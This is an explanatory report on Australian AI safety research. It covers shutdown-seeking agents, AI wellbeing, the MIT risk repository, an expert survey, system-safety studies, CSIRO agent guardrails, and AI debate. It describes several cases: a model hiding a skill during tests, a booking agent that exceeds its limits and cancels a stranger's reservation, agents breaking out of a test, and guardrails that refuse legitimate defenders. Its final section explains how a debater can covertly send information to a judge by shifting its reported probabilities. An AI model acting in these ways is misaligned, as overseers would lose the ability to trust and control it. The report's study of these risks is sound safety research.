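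J. Dmitri Gallow, who worked at the same ACU institute as Goldstein, questioned the premise of both arguments. Using decision theory, he found that agents with randomly chosen desires tended to have reason to protect those desires and keep their options open, but did not have all the dangerous drives that Nick Bostrom had proposed. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Gallow sees "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks it is vastly overstated as a reason to expect catastrophe by default. If he is right, there is less need for shutdown-seeking AI.

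### Could a language agent be well or badly off?

In *AI Wellbeing*, which first circulated in 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. According to one leading theory, someone's life goes well when their desires are satisfied. On many theories of mind, a state counts as a desire if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, and a language agent's written goals seem to do that. Together these theories imply that a language agent can be well or badly off even if it feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have proved this, and they take the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

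Critics have disputed each step. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) considers the three main theories of wellbeing, based on pleasure, desire and a list of objective goods, and concludes that their best versions do not imply that current AI systems have wellbeing. Others doubt that stored sentences amount to beliefs and desires at all. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues that only beings that can feel have welfare, and thinks the opposite view has stranger implications than his own. *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs* reports that language models try to end bad experiences when they can, and that several measures of this "functional wellbeing" agree more closely in larger models. Such experiments may not settle the matter, because a critic like Veit can accept the results and still ask whether the models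 feel anything.

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, the shutdown proposal raises a moral problem. On the desire theory, switching off a shutdown-seeking agent would benefit it, while the barrier that makes it useful would frustrate its only desire. Bradley and Saad (2025) examine the general tension between controlling AI systems and treating them decently in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*.

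### The end of the Dianoia Institute

ACU set up the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy in 2019 and recruited researchers from around the world, some of whom gave up permanent jobs elsewhere. At least some of the money for its AI safety work came from abroad. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were fellows of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the fellowship supported the wellbeing paper. They also entered the language-agents paper in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, an American funder.

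In September 2023 the university proposed to close the institute. Honi Soit, the University of Sydney's student newspaper, reported that the institute's fifteen researchers could apply for the four new philosophy posts that would replace it. In a statement published by Leiter Reports (2023), the institute said that the jobs of 13 philosophers and 35 academics in other humanities subjects were at risk, while the Australasian Association of Philosophy put the number of philosophers at 10.

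The university's reasons were partly financial. CathNews NZ's *Lamenting the Australian Catholic University* (2023) reports surpluses of more than $30 million in 2020 and 2021, a deficit of $8 million in 2022, and a forecast deficit of over $30 million for 2023. Abid Khan, a deputy vice-chancellor, told Times Higher Education that the changes would bring research and teaching closer together. Jacobin's *In Australian Universities, There Is No Such Thing as a Secure Job* (2023) instead blamed spending on consultants and executive salaries. The cuts removed the base from which Goldstein had worked, though they were not aimed at AI safety, which was a small part of the institute's work.

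Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, later reported that ACU was closing the institute and laying off most of its scholars. Goldstein was at the University of Hong Kong by the time the shutdown paper appeared in June 2024. Gallow went to the University of Southern California, and Robinson left ANU for the University of British Columbia.

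## AI risk catalogues and system-safety studies in Queensland

Two groups in Queensland study a much wider range of dangers than the loss of control over a capable AI, which Goldstein and Robinson designed their shutdown-seeking agent to address. Researchers at the University of Queensland in Brisbane have helped to build the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that others have described. The project is led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At the University of the Sunshine Coast, north of Brisbane, Paul Salmon's group imagines a future AI system in detail and works out how it could fail together with the people and organisations around it.

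### Building the repository

By 2024, researchers, companies and governments had published dozens of lists of AI risks, and often used one word, such as "privacy", for different things. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, combined these lists. They used evidence synthesis, which is common in medicine and combines many studies under rules that researchers fix beforehand. After registering their plan in April 2024, they worked in five steps:

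1. They searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a word such as "risk" or "hazard".
2. Two people screened the results with software that learns from each decision and shows the most promising records first. Among other conditions for stopping, they had to find nothing relevant in 50 records in a row.
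3. They followed references backwards and citations forwards, and asked experts, including the authors of the documents they had chosen, what was missing.
4. They copied each risk into a database under the name and description that its authors had given it.
5. They sorted the entries by a method called best-fit framework synthesis.

The team knew of four papers that any good search should find. During screening, the software ranked one of them several thousand records down the queue. The screeners switched to a different ranking model, and the paper then appeared within the first two records. This is reassuring about the final selection, though a relevant paper that nobody on the team knew of would have been harder to recover.

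They kept only documents that proposed their own classification and covered several kinds of risk in several sectors. The 43 that qualified yielded 777 risks for the first release in August 2024.

In best-fit framework synthesis, researchers sort a sample of entries into the most suitable existing classification, revise the categories to accommodate entries that don't fit, and repeat until the scheme can hold all the relevant entries. Slattery and his co-authors found that some published lists described how risks come about and others described the resulting harms, so they made two taxonomies. For causes, they revised a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy three times. For harms, they began with a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Many entries about unreliable systems, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers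 did not fit into any of its six areas. The team added a seventh area for failures of the AI system itself and placed the other entries within the existing areas.

The MIT AI Risk Repository remains open to suggestions. Its maintainers accepted 22 of the 44 documents that people proposed between May 2024 and March 2025, and nine of 78 between then and December 2025. Those nine added about 200 risk categories, according to the *Repository Update* (2025). The resulting fourth version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

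Peter Slattery, of the MIT research group FutureTech, collected and analysed the data with Alexander Saeri, Emily Grundy and Jess Graham. Michael Noetel helped design the method and run the project. Graham and Noetel belong to the University of Queensland's School of Psychology, and Saeri's later papers list both the university and MIT as his affiliations. Noetel is now the corresponding author, and MIT and Queensland researchers maintain the database together. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, paid for the work.

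### Sorting risks by cause and by harm

The causal taxonomy classifies each entry using three questions. Each question has two main answers and an "other" option for entries that are ambiguous or fit both. The latest "other" shares for entity and intent are the remainder after subtracting the shares of the two main answers.

| Question | Answer | Meaning | August 2024 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
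| Entity | Human | A person's decision or action causes the risk | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | Another cause, or an unclear one | 15% | about 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | The outcome is an unexpected result of pursuing a goal | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 27% | about 30% |
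| Timing | Before deployment | The risk occurs before release | 10% | 13% |
| | After deployment | The risk occurs once the model is trained and released | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | Both stages, or no stage given | 24% | 25% |

The domain taxonomy sorts entries by the type of hazard or harm. The first release had 23 subdomains, and the team later added a 24th for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. The figures below come from the first release. The number after each subdomain is its share of all 777 risks, and the last column gives the share of documents that mentioned the domain.

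| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (8%); exposure to toxic content (6%); unequal performance across groups (2%) | 16% | 71% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (7%); security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems (7%) | 14% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (5%); pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality (1%) | 7% | 44% |
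| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (5%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (5%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4%) | 14% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (5%); loss of human agency and autonomy (4%) | 8% | 41% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits (4%); inequality and worse jobs (4%); devaluation of human effort (3%); competitive dynamics (1%); governance failure (4%); environmental harm (2%) | 18% | 73% |
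| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values (8%); dangerous capabilities (4%); lack of capability or robustness (9%); lack of transparency or interpretability (3%); AI welfare and rights (under 1%); multi-agent risks (added later) | 24% | 76% |

Much of the work in the preceding sections would fall into the last domain. The subdomain for an AI that pursues its own goals covers reward hacking, as with the racing boat, and goal misgeneralisation, as with the mouse that ran to the corner. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about wellbeing would go under AI welfare, which only two of the 74 documents in the latest version discuss. Multi-agent risks appear in 7 per cent of the documents. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

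### A deceptive model in both taxonomies

Suppose a model works out that it is being tested, hides a skill that its developers would object to, and uses the skill after release. In the causal taxonomy, the entity is the AI, because the model does the deceiving, and the risk is intentional, because the model was trying to produce a misleading test result. The timing depends on what the source describes. If it describes only the misleading test, the risk occurs before deployment. If it also describes the later harm, the risk covers both stages, and the coder would choose "other".

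The domain is harder to decide because two subdomains mention deception. One covers misaligned systems, which may deceive people to reach their own goals. The other covers dangerous capabilities, including deception, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. Slattery and his co-authors accept that a risk can span several subdomains, but their coders put each entry only in the most relevant one. A paper about a model's hidden goal would probably go under misalignment, and a paper that lists deception among the abilities evaluators should test for would go under dangerous capabilities. Anyone looking for every entry on deception therefore has to search both.

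A small change to the story would change the entry's classification considerably. If a dishonest engineer had trained the model to hide the skill, the entity would be human and the domain might be security. If the company had cut its tests short to beat a rival, the entry would belong under competitive dynamics. The classification depends on how an author told the story because the team deliberately coded each risk in its authors' terms and tried not to add their own interpretation.

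### What the counts measure

The repository holds 1,725 descriptions of risks, many of which repeat the same risks. If 20 documents each warn about biased decisions, the repository gets at least 20 entries on bias, and a document that divides privacy into ten kinds adds ten entries where another adds one. A risk's share of the entries therefore reflects how many documents discuss it and how finely they divide it, not how likely or severe it is. Competitive dynamics made up 1 per cent of the entries in 2024, but experts later ranked them among the most severe risks.

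The share of entries that attribute a risk to an AI system fell from 51 to 42 per cent between versions, but this may partly reflect the 31 documents the team had added, since different authors emphasise different causes. Slattery and colleagues point out that few entries concern risks before deployment, and that researchers who focus on released products could overlook dangers that arise during development. They also say that the right balance depends on how often each kind of harm occurs, and their review did not collect evidence on this.

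The repository also depends on what others have published. About 93 per cent of the documents date from after 2020, and most are preprints or conference papers. The team excluded work in languages other than English and specialised lists for fields such as medicine, so a hospital would need other sources for more detailed risks. One person coded each entry, consulting the others about difficult ones, and 13 per cent of the entries fall outside the domain taxonomy. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk the same way. Such a test would be important for entries like the deceptive model, where the choice between two subdomains depends on emphasis.

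### Mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 831 measures that people might take to address the risks, drawn from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It was quicker to compile than the repository because the team chose widely discussed documents by judgement instead of searching exhaustively. They tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or left out items, so people did the extraction.

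They considered sorting the measures by the stage of risk management, by who carries them out, or by the risk they address. Combining two other schemes worked best, one based on the stages of an AI system's life and the other on whether a measure acts on the technology or on people. The combined scheme covered all but 16 of the measures.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board structure and oversight; risk management; protections against conflicts of interest; whistleblower reporting and protection; frameworks for safety decisions; management of environmental impact; assessment of societal impact |
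| Technical and security | Model and infrastructure security; model alignment; model safety engineering; content safety controls |
| Operational process | Testing and auditing; data governance; access management; staged deployment; monitoring after deployment; incident response and recovery |
| Transparency and accountability | System documentation; risk disclosure; incident reporting; governance disclosure; access for third parties; user rights and recourse |

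Governance and oversight accounts for 248 of the 831 measures, or 30 per cent. The totals again reflect how finely each source document divides its measures. Two government documents, one from the American standards agency NIST and one from the British science department, supply 373 measures, while a California bill supplies ten.

The clearest finding by Saeri and his co-authors is that "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its faults, is used for different activities done by different people, so two companies that both promise it may have promised different things. A shared vocabulary would help a regulator notice this but not decide which measures to require, because the catalogue contains no evidence on how well any of them works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project to which the repository belongs, has guidance asking AI assistants that use its data to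 keep the measures separate from evidence of their effectiveness.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to find out which risks matter most. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Simon Goldstein took part, and Salmon and his colleague Scott McLean are among the paper's co-authors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the data or the analysis.

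For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses of more than US$100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. An expert who gave 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic would be estimating a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The panel gave similar ratings to the five risks it thought most severe.

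The experts did this first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 as things are (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
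| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The five averages are nearly identical, so their order means little. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. It rated 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or more as things are, and none below 5 per cent even with such efforts.

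These numbers look very high, partly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower than the usual one in AI safety, and a financial loss with no deaths can meet it. During a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from US$10 billion because some risks already cost more than that in a year. They accept that some experts may have thought mostly about money, which is easier to count than damage to democracy. Many panellists also volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. People who have chosen to study a danger may well rate it highly. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, and don't claim that they predict how often such events will happen.

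Forecasting tournaments give much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these are for an event that kills at least 800 million people, so the two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly. Saeri and his co-authors report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is weak support, because an order of magnitude either side of 20 per cent covers everything from 2 to 100 per cent.

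The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable and who should act. It rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned the main responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies. For these ratings, the researchers counted agreement only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matched it. Of the ratings of extreme vulnerability, 81 per cent met this test, compared with 14 per cent of the ratings of moderate vulnerability.

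AI welfare caused confusion throughout the study. None of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, and some experts who assigned responsibility for AI welfare were thinking of harm to people. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low score to mean it is unimportant.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws policy lessons from its survey of experts and presents them as the experts' own. The lessons are stronger controls, enforced rules and international coordination. Many of the experts might agree, but the survey did not ask them which policies would work. It asked them to imagine "pragmatic" efforts without saying what these were, so one expert may have pictured better testing and another a new regulator.

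### Who uses the repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that policymakers, companies and researchers around the world use its resources, and that the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, cites them. The best-documented uses are in further research, much of it by the same team and its partners. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the team worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to sort over 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents by the risks they cover and other criteria.

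The taxonomies have also been useful for classifying past harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts reported incidents by domain, cause, severity and the people affected, and the AI Incident Database, an independent public collection of news reports about AI failures, shows the repository's categories beside its own entries. Such data could eventually correct the experts' guesses, at least for common harms like fraud. They would be little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters, and they exclude incidents that nobody reports.

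Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design. A welfare department using them to review a chatbot before release, for example, might notice that it had tested for bias but had not considered whether its staff would rely on the chatbot too much. CSIRO's Data61 has built a question bank for much the same purpose. There is no public evidence yet that a checklist of this kind has changed what an organisation released.

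### System safety on the Sunshine Coast

Coders using the causal taxonomy must choose between a human cause and an AI cause, or fall back on "other". Slattery and his co-authors admit that this is a simplification, because many risks come from people and machines acting together. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors (the study of how people work with machines and within organisations), has spent his career studying such combinations. His earlier research included road crashes and other accidents.

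In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, Paul Matthew Salmon traces his interest in AI safety to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in 1983 that engineers who automate the easy parts of a job leave people with the hard parts, and with less practice at them. An official who approves 200 of a chatbot's recommendations a day may no longer be good at spotting the one that is wrong. Salmon regards some of the risks of AI as existential, and believes that applying the theory and methods of his own field is the key to managing them.

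McLean, Salmon and four colleagues began with a review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), for which they found only 16 eligible peer-reviewed articles. The risks in these articles included systems escaping their owners' control, acquiring unsafe goals, having poor ethics or values, and threatening human existence. Most of the evidence was philosophical argument and a few modelling exercises. The reviewers complained that the articles rarely defined what the imagined system could do or where people would use it. The AI Risk Repository later included the review as a source.

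The group's next studies tried to fill that gap by describing particular systems. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), McLean, Salmon and their co-authors imagined an artificial general intelligence that manages a road transport system. They mapped the tasks, the people and machines that do them, and the information they need as three connected networks. They then broke the links one at a time and asked what would happen if the information on each link never arrived. If a police report of a crash did not reach the AI, for instance, it might keep sending traffic towards the crash.

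The analysts found 363 risks to the system's four goals, which were safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. They also identified dangers outside those goals, including the AI escaping human control and acting to preserve itself. The total depends on how many links the analysts drew, so a more detailed diagram would have produced more risks. The method is good at exposing ordinary failures that a designer might miss, because it makes the analyst consider every connection. It offers much less evidence about self-preservation, which the analysts foresaw by reasoning about the goals such an AI might have. Gallow's and Goldstein's arguments about instrumental convergence examine that question in more depth.

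*When tomorrow comes* (2024), by Salmon and colleagues, applied the same method to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an artificial general intelligence. They added a second method that starts from a diagram of what the system is for, what it does and what it is made of, and asks what would happen if each part failed. They sorted the results into five groups:

- poor performance
- misaligned goals
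- superintelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities or authority to the machine

They judged that existing defence design processes could handle most of the performance risks, but that the risks from misaligned goals and superintelligence were new to conventional safety management. They recommended addressing these new risks with controls on the developers, inside the AI itself, and in the wider organisation and its rules.

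The recommendation for controls inside the AI is the hardest to carry out. Hutter's students and Murfet work on this problem, which Salmon's methods do not solve. Salmon's group systematically describes everything else that has to go right, such as a commander hearing in time that the aircraft has changed its plan. Both studies rest on imagined designs, however, and a real system might have few of the same links. Nobody can check the results against an accident record, as Salmon could when he studied roads.

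The ARC funded this research through Discovery, its standard scheme for individual projects. Unusually for this field, the grant was specifically for the risks of artificial general intelligence, and it went to accident researchers.

In July 2026 Charlton announced that Salmon would start that month as Safety Science Research Lead at the Australian AI Safety Institute, under its head, Kate Conroy. Some of the institute's other staff have worked at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Charlton did not say what Salmon would study. The institute's project with the Gradient Institute on interacting agents would suit his methods, since he has already drawn diagrams of tasks, actors and information to find failures that no single actor causes.

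## Responsible AI engineering and agent safety at CSIRO's Data61

While the Queensland researchers catalogue AI risks, Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu lead a team at CSIRO's Data61 that catalogues what developers can do about them. According to CSIRO, their Software Systems group is known for software architecture, blockchain and business processes as well as responsible AI. The group approaches responsible AI as software engineers would, working on the software, records and people around AI models and mostly leaving the models' internals to others. This makes sense because Australia gets its most capable models from abroad.

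### From principles to patterns

In 2019 the federal government adopted eight voluntary AI ethics principles, which grew out of a Data61 discussion paper. The principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, are each described in a sentence or two. Lu, Zhu and their colleagues thought this was too little guidance for people building AI systems. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers about how they applied such principles, published the results in 2022, and began to rewrite the advice as patterns.

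A pattern describes a recurring problem in a certain kind of project, a solution that others have used, and the solution's drawbacks. Software engineers have shared advice in this form since the 1990s. Lu's group drew on academic papers and industry documents for its Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue. The catalogue offers more than 60 practices, according to Lu in *Software Systems Research Group*. Some are for the people who govern AI, such as setting up an ethics committee. Others change how a development team works, such as repeating the risk assessment after release. The rest are features of the product, such as a switch that hands control from the AI back to a person.

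The group's question bank helps a team find out which of these practices it lacks. The first version, in 2023, had 293 questions. The group took them from five established frameworks for AI risk, refined them, and sorted them by Australia's eight principles. The bank has since grown to more than 300 questions. A later version links detailed questions for engineers to broad ones for executives, so that managers have to base a "yes" on answers from people who know the system. The group also offers more than 100 risk metrics.

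### Accountability in the welfare chatbot

Under Australia's accountability principle, the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life should be identifiable, and people should be able to oversee the system. In the welfare chatbot example, a claimant whom the department refused in March might appeal in June, by which time the supplier may have updated the underlying model twice. An assessor using the question bank would want to know whether the department could still find out what the chatbot had read and recommended, and who had approved the refusal.

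If the answer is no, one of the patterns applies. The ethical black box is an idea that the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka put forward in 2017, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. To build one, the department would have to settle several points:

- **What to record.** The minimum is probably the model's version, its instructions, the documents it read, its recommendation, and the name and decision of the official.
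- **When to record it.** If the chatbot writes the record before the official sees the recommendation, nobody can act on an unrecorded one. But if the recorder breaks down, claims stop too.
- **Who can change it.** The team that runs the chatbot should not be able to edit the record, so an auditor might hold a copy.
- **How long to keep it.** The record has to outlast the time limit for appeals, but it contains payslips and medical certificates, which are a reason to delete it soon afterwards.

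The department could then measure the result. Every three months, it might draw 100 past refusals at random and count how many it could reconstruct in full.

The recorder shows what went into the chatbot and what came out but not why, and Turpin's experiments are a reason to distrust the chatbot's own explanation. Management also has to decide who is accountable for a mistake, which is the first practice in the federal *Guidance for AI Adoption* of 2025. CSIRO developed the guidance with the government's National AI Centre. Its six practices condense the ten guardrails of a voluntary safety standard from 2024.

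### Agents that find their own route

The group has increasingly studied AI agents. In CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), Zhu describes an Australian who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The booking software displayed restrictions to human visitors but did not enforce them, so the agent booked further ahead than the restrictions allowed. When the user asked for a higher place on a waiting list, the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation. Zhu thinks more rules may help but can't be enough, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find.

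Lu and Zhu's answer begins with a reference architecture, a standard plan of the parts that an agent needs and how they connect. It has parts for working out the user's goal, remembering, planning and using tools. It also has safety components, such as one that reassesses risk while the agent works and another that records what the agent does. In the gym case, the planner would have had to submit the step "cancel this reservation" to the risk component before the step reached the booking software.

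A separate catalogue gives 18 design patterns for agents and a procedure for choosing among them. One set of patterns covers who reviews an agent's plan. The agent can review its own plan cheaply, but it may repeat the error that produced the plan. A second model can review it at extra cost, but may miss the same errors as the first. A person can also review it, but this is slow and defeats part of the purpose of having an agent. The gym assistant might sensibly have checked its own plan for ordinary bookings and asked its user before doing anything to somebody else's booking.

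The group applied James Reason's Swiss cheese model, from accident research, to guardrails, the checks that keep an agent's behaviour within limits while it runs. Every safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A designer should therefore put guardrails at several points: on the user's request, the agent's goal, its plan, its use of each tool and its final answer. If three guardrails each miss one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same language model and the same trick fools it each time, they still miss one in ten. Layers help most when they are of different kinds. For example, a filter that reads the agent's plan is unlikely to fail at the same time as an account restriction that prevents the agent from cancelling other people's bookings.

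Guardrails can also block legitimate users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhu recounts that when Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. He concludes that alignment depends on context and authority, and asks how much judgement should be built into the model and how much should be left to a separate supervisory system. He also asks whether that system should be controlled by the company that made the model or by the organisation or country that uses it. Australia can influence the supervisory system far more than it can influence the model.

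Logs let a supervisor see what an agent did. A useful log records the agent's goal, each version of its plan, every model or tool call, and every guardrail it triggered, and links them so that an investigator can trace a request from start to finish. The group calls the wider practice AgentOps, after the methods software companies use to monitor their services.

The same reasoning applies to evaluation. Data61's Ming Ding has demonstrated a tool that uses models such as GPT and Claude to review research papers or funding proposals against set criteria, under human oversight. A benchmark score for the underlying model would be little evidence of whether the tool is fair, because fairness also depends on the criteria, the documents the tool can access, and whether reviewers read its justifications or just accept its marks. Lu and Zhu have therefore argued for evaluating the whole system, and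 for repeating the evaluation after release.

### Whether the frameworks reduce harm

Most of these tools have had little testing of their own.

| Tool | What the group based it on | How the group tested or supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI patterns | Academic and industry documents | Examples of existing use |
| Question bank | Five risk frameworks | Case studies with AI projects |
| Agent reference architecture | Its earlier patterns and existing agent designs | Comparison with the designs of two real agents |
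| Agent design patterns | A systematic review of research | Examples of existing use |
| Layered guardrails | A systematic review of research | Argument, without an experiment |
| Agent logging | A review of existing tools | Argument, without an experiment |
| Evaluation of whole systems | Terms and practices from AI, software engineering and governance | Argument, without an experiment |

The comparison with two real agents showed that the architecture had a place for their parts, but it could not show that an agent built to the plan would do less damage. The case studies are better evidence because people used the question bank on real projects, but finding more risks on paper does not necessarily reduce harm. In CSIRO (2025), Ding says that making AI responsible by design mitigates risk from the beginning, which is a reasonable engineering judgement, but he offers no measurement to support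 it. CSIRO also invites companies to try its patterns and tools and share feedback from their industry, which will show whether they find the tools convenient.

Medical researchers have tested the same question. In 2009, eight hospitals in different countries reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent once staff began using a short safety checklist. Five years later, a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the government had encouraged checklists, found no significant fall. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. People using a bank of 300 questions could easily do the same, especially if a manager wants the project finished.

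Defenders of frameworks can fairly reply that engineers adopted many good practices, such as keeping backups, without waiting for a trial, and that severe failures are too rare for any one organisation to measure. This argument applies better to some of the catalogue than to the rest. A team can test a guardrail by attacking it a thousand times and counting what gets through, and can test a recorder by trying to reconstruct old decisions. Ethics committees and question banks are harder to test because their effect depends on what people do with them.

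A trial would still be possible. A government agency with 40 AI projects could randomly assign half of them to use the question bank, and have outside testers look for faults in all 40 before release. The group has partners who could take part. It has worked on a tax assistant with the company Empathetic AI and on retrieval systems for the bank Westpac, and it is helping the Audit Office of New South Wales explore how AI can support government audits. The state's auditor-general has called the early signs encouraging, but until someone runs a trial, the catalogues are best treated as well-organised professional advice.

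### Testing other people's models

Data61 has also helped test real models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, a founding member, had no institute of its own when the network ran these tests in 2025, so its industry department drew on researchers from Data61, the Gradient Institute, the University of New South Wales, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

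One exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, in which testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI judge marked the answers.

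The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and for some kinds of harm than for others. The AI judge's reliability also varied. This is a problem for any laboratory that checks its models mainly with other models, because the judge may be least reliable in the languages where the safeguards are weakest. The testers also found that literal translation was not enough, and that prompts needed to fit the culture of the people who would use them.

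In the later exercise on agents, Singapore's institute led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the British institute led the work on cyber security. The testers ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, they mainly wanted to improve testing methods, so they did not rank the agents by safety.

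The department's main concern was that a test may check only an agent's final answer and not how it got there. The gym assistant would have passed such a test, since it improved its user's place on the list as asked. A tester would have had to read the log to notice the stranger's cancelled booking. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent leaks private data in one run out of 20, a tester who runs the task ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it happen.

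### Overseeing a system that knows more

Charlton told the 2026 forum that CSIRO was leading a project on how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale, with support from the Australian AI Safety Institute and British partners. He expected results later in the year. The first published work that fits his description, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), appeared in September and acknowledges the institute's collaboration and funding from the industry department. It examines a weakness in AI debate, a well-known proposal for scalable oversight (supervising systems that can do things their supervisors cannot check unaided).

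In a debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, now at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed the method in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. Rayne Holland and his co-authors at CSIRO studied a mathematical version that Irving and others published in 2024. One debater, A, claims that a long computation would probably end in "yes". Some steps in the computation may call for human judgement. The debate works as follows:

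1. At each step, A states the probability that the next bit of the computation is a 1.
2. The opponent, B, either accepts this figure or challenges it.
3. If B accepts, the two debaters draw the bit at random with that probability and move on.
4. If B challenges, the judge samples that one step many times, compares the result with A's figure, and decides the debate.
5. If B never challenges, the last bit decides the debate.

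The judge therefore checks one step at most, however long the computation is.

Holland and colleagues' objection is that A can usually win in many different ways, and can choose among them for a purpose of its own. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A can prove that it is, while picking evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about. They write $\Phi$ for A's success at the official task and $\Psi$ for its success at the hidden one. A then chooses its strategy to maximise

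$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi + \lambda\Psi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi]\ge\gamma$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that A gives to its hidden aim and $\gamma$ is the lowest rate of success it will accept. In the debate, $\Phi$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. $\Psi$ is the amount of information, in bits, that the judge's view of the debate contains about a second hypothesis, such as the one about maintenance.

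A can send this information by slightly shifting the probabilities it reports. It adds a small amount $\Delta$ to each one if the second hypothesis is true and subtracts $\Delta$ if it is false. The bits then come up 1 slightly more or less often, which becomes detectable over a long debate.

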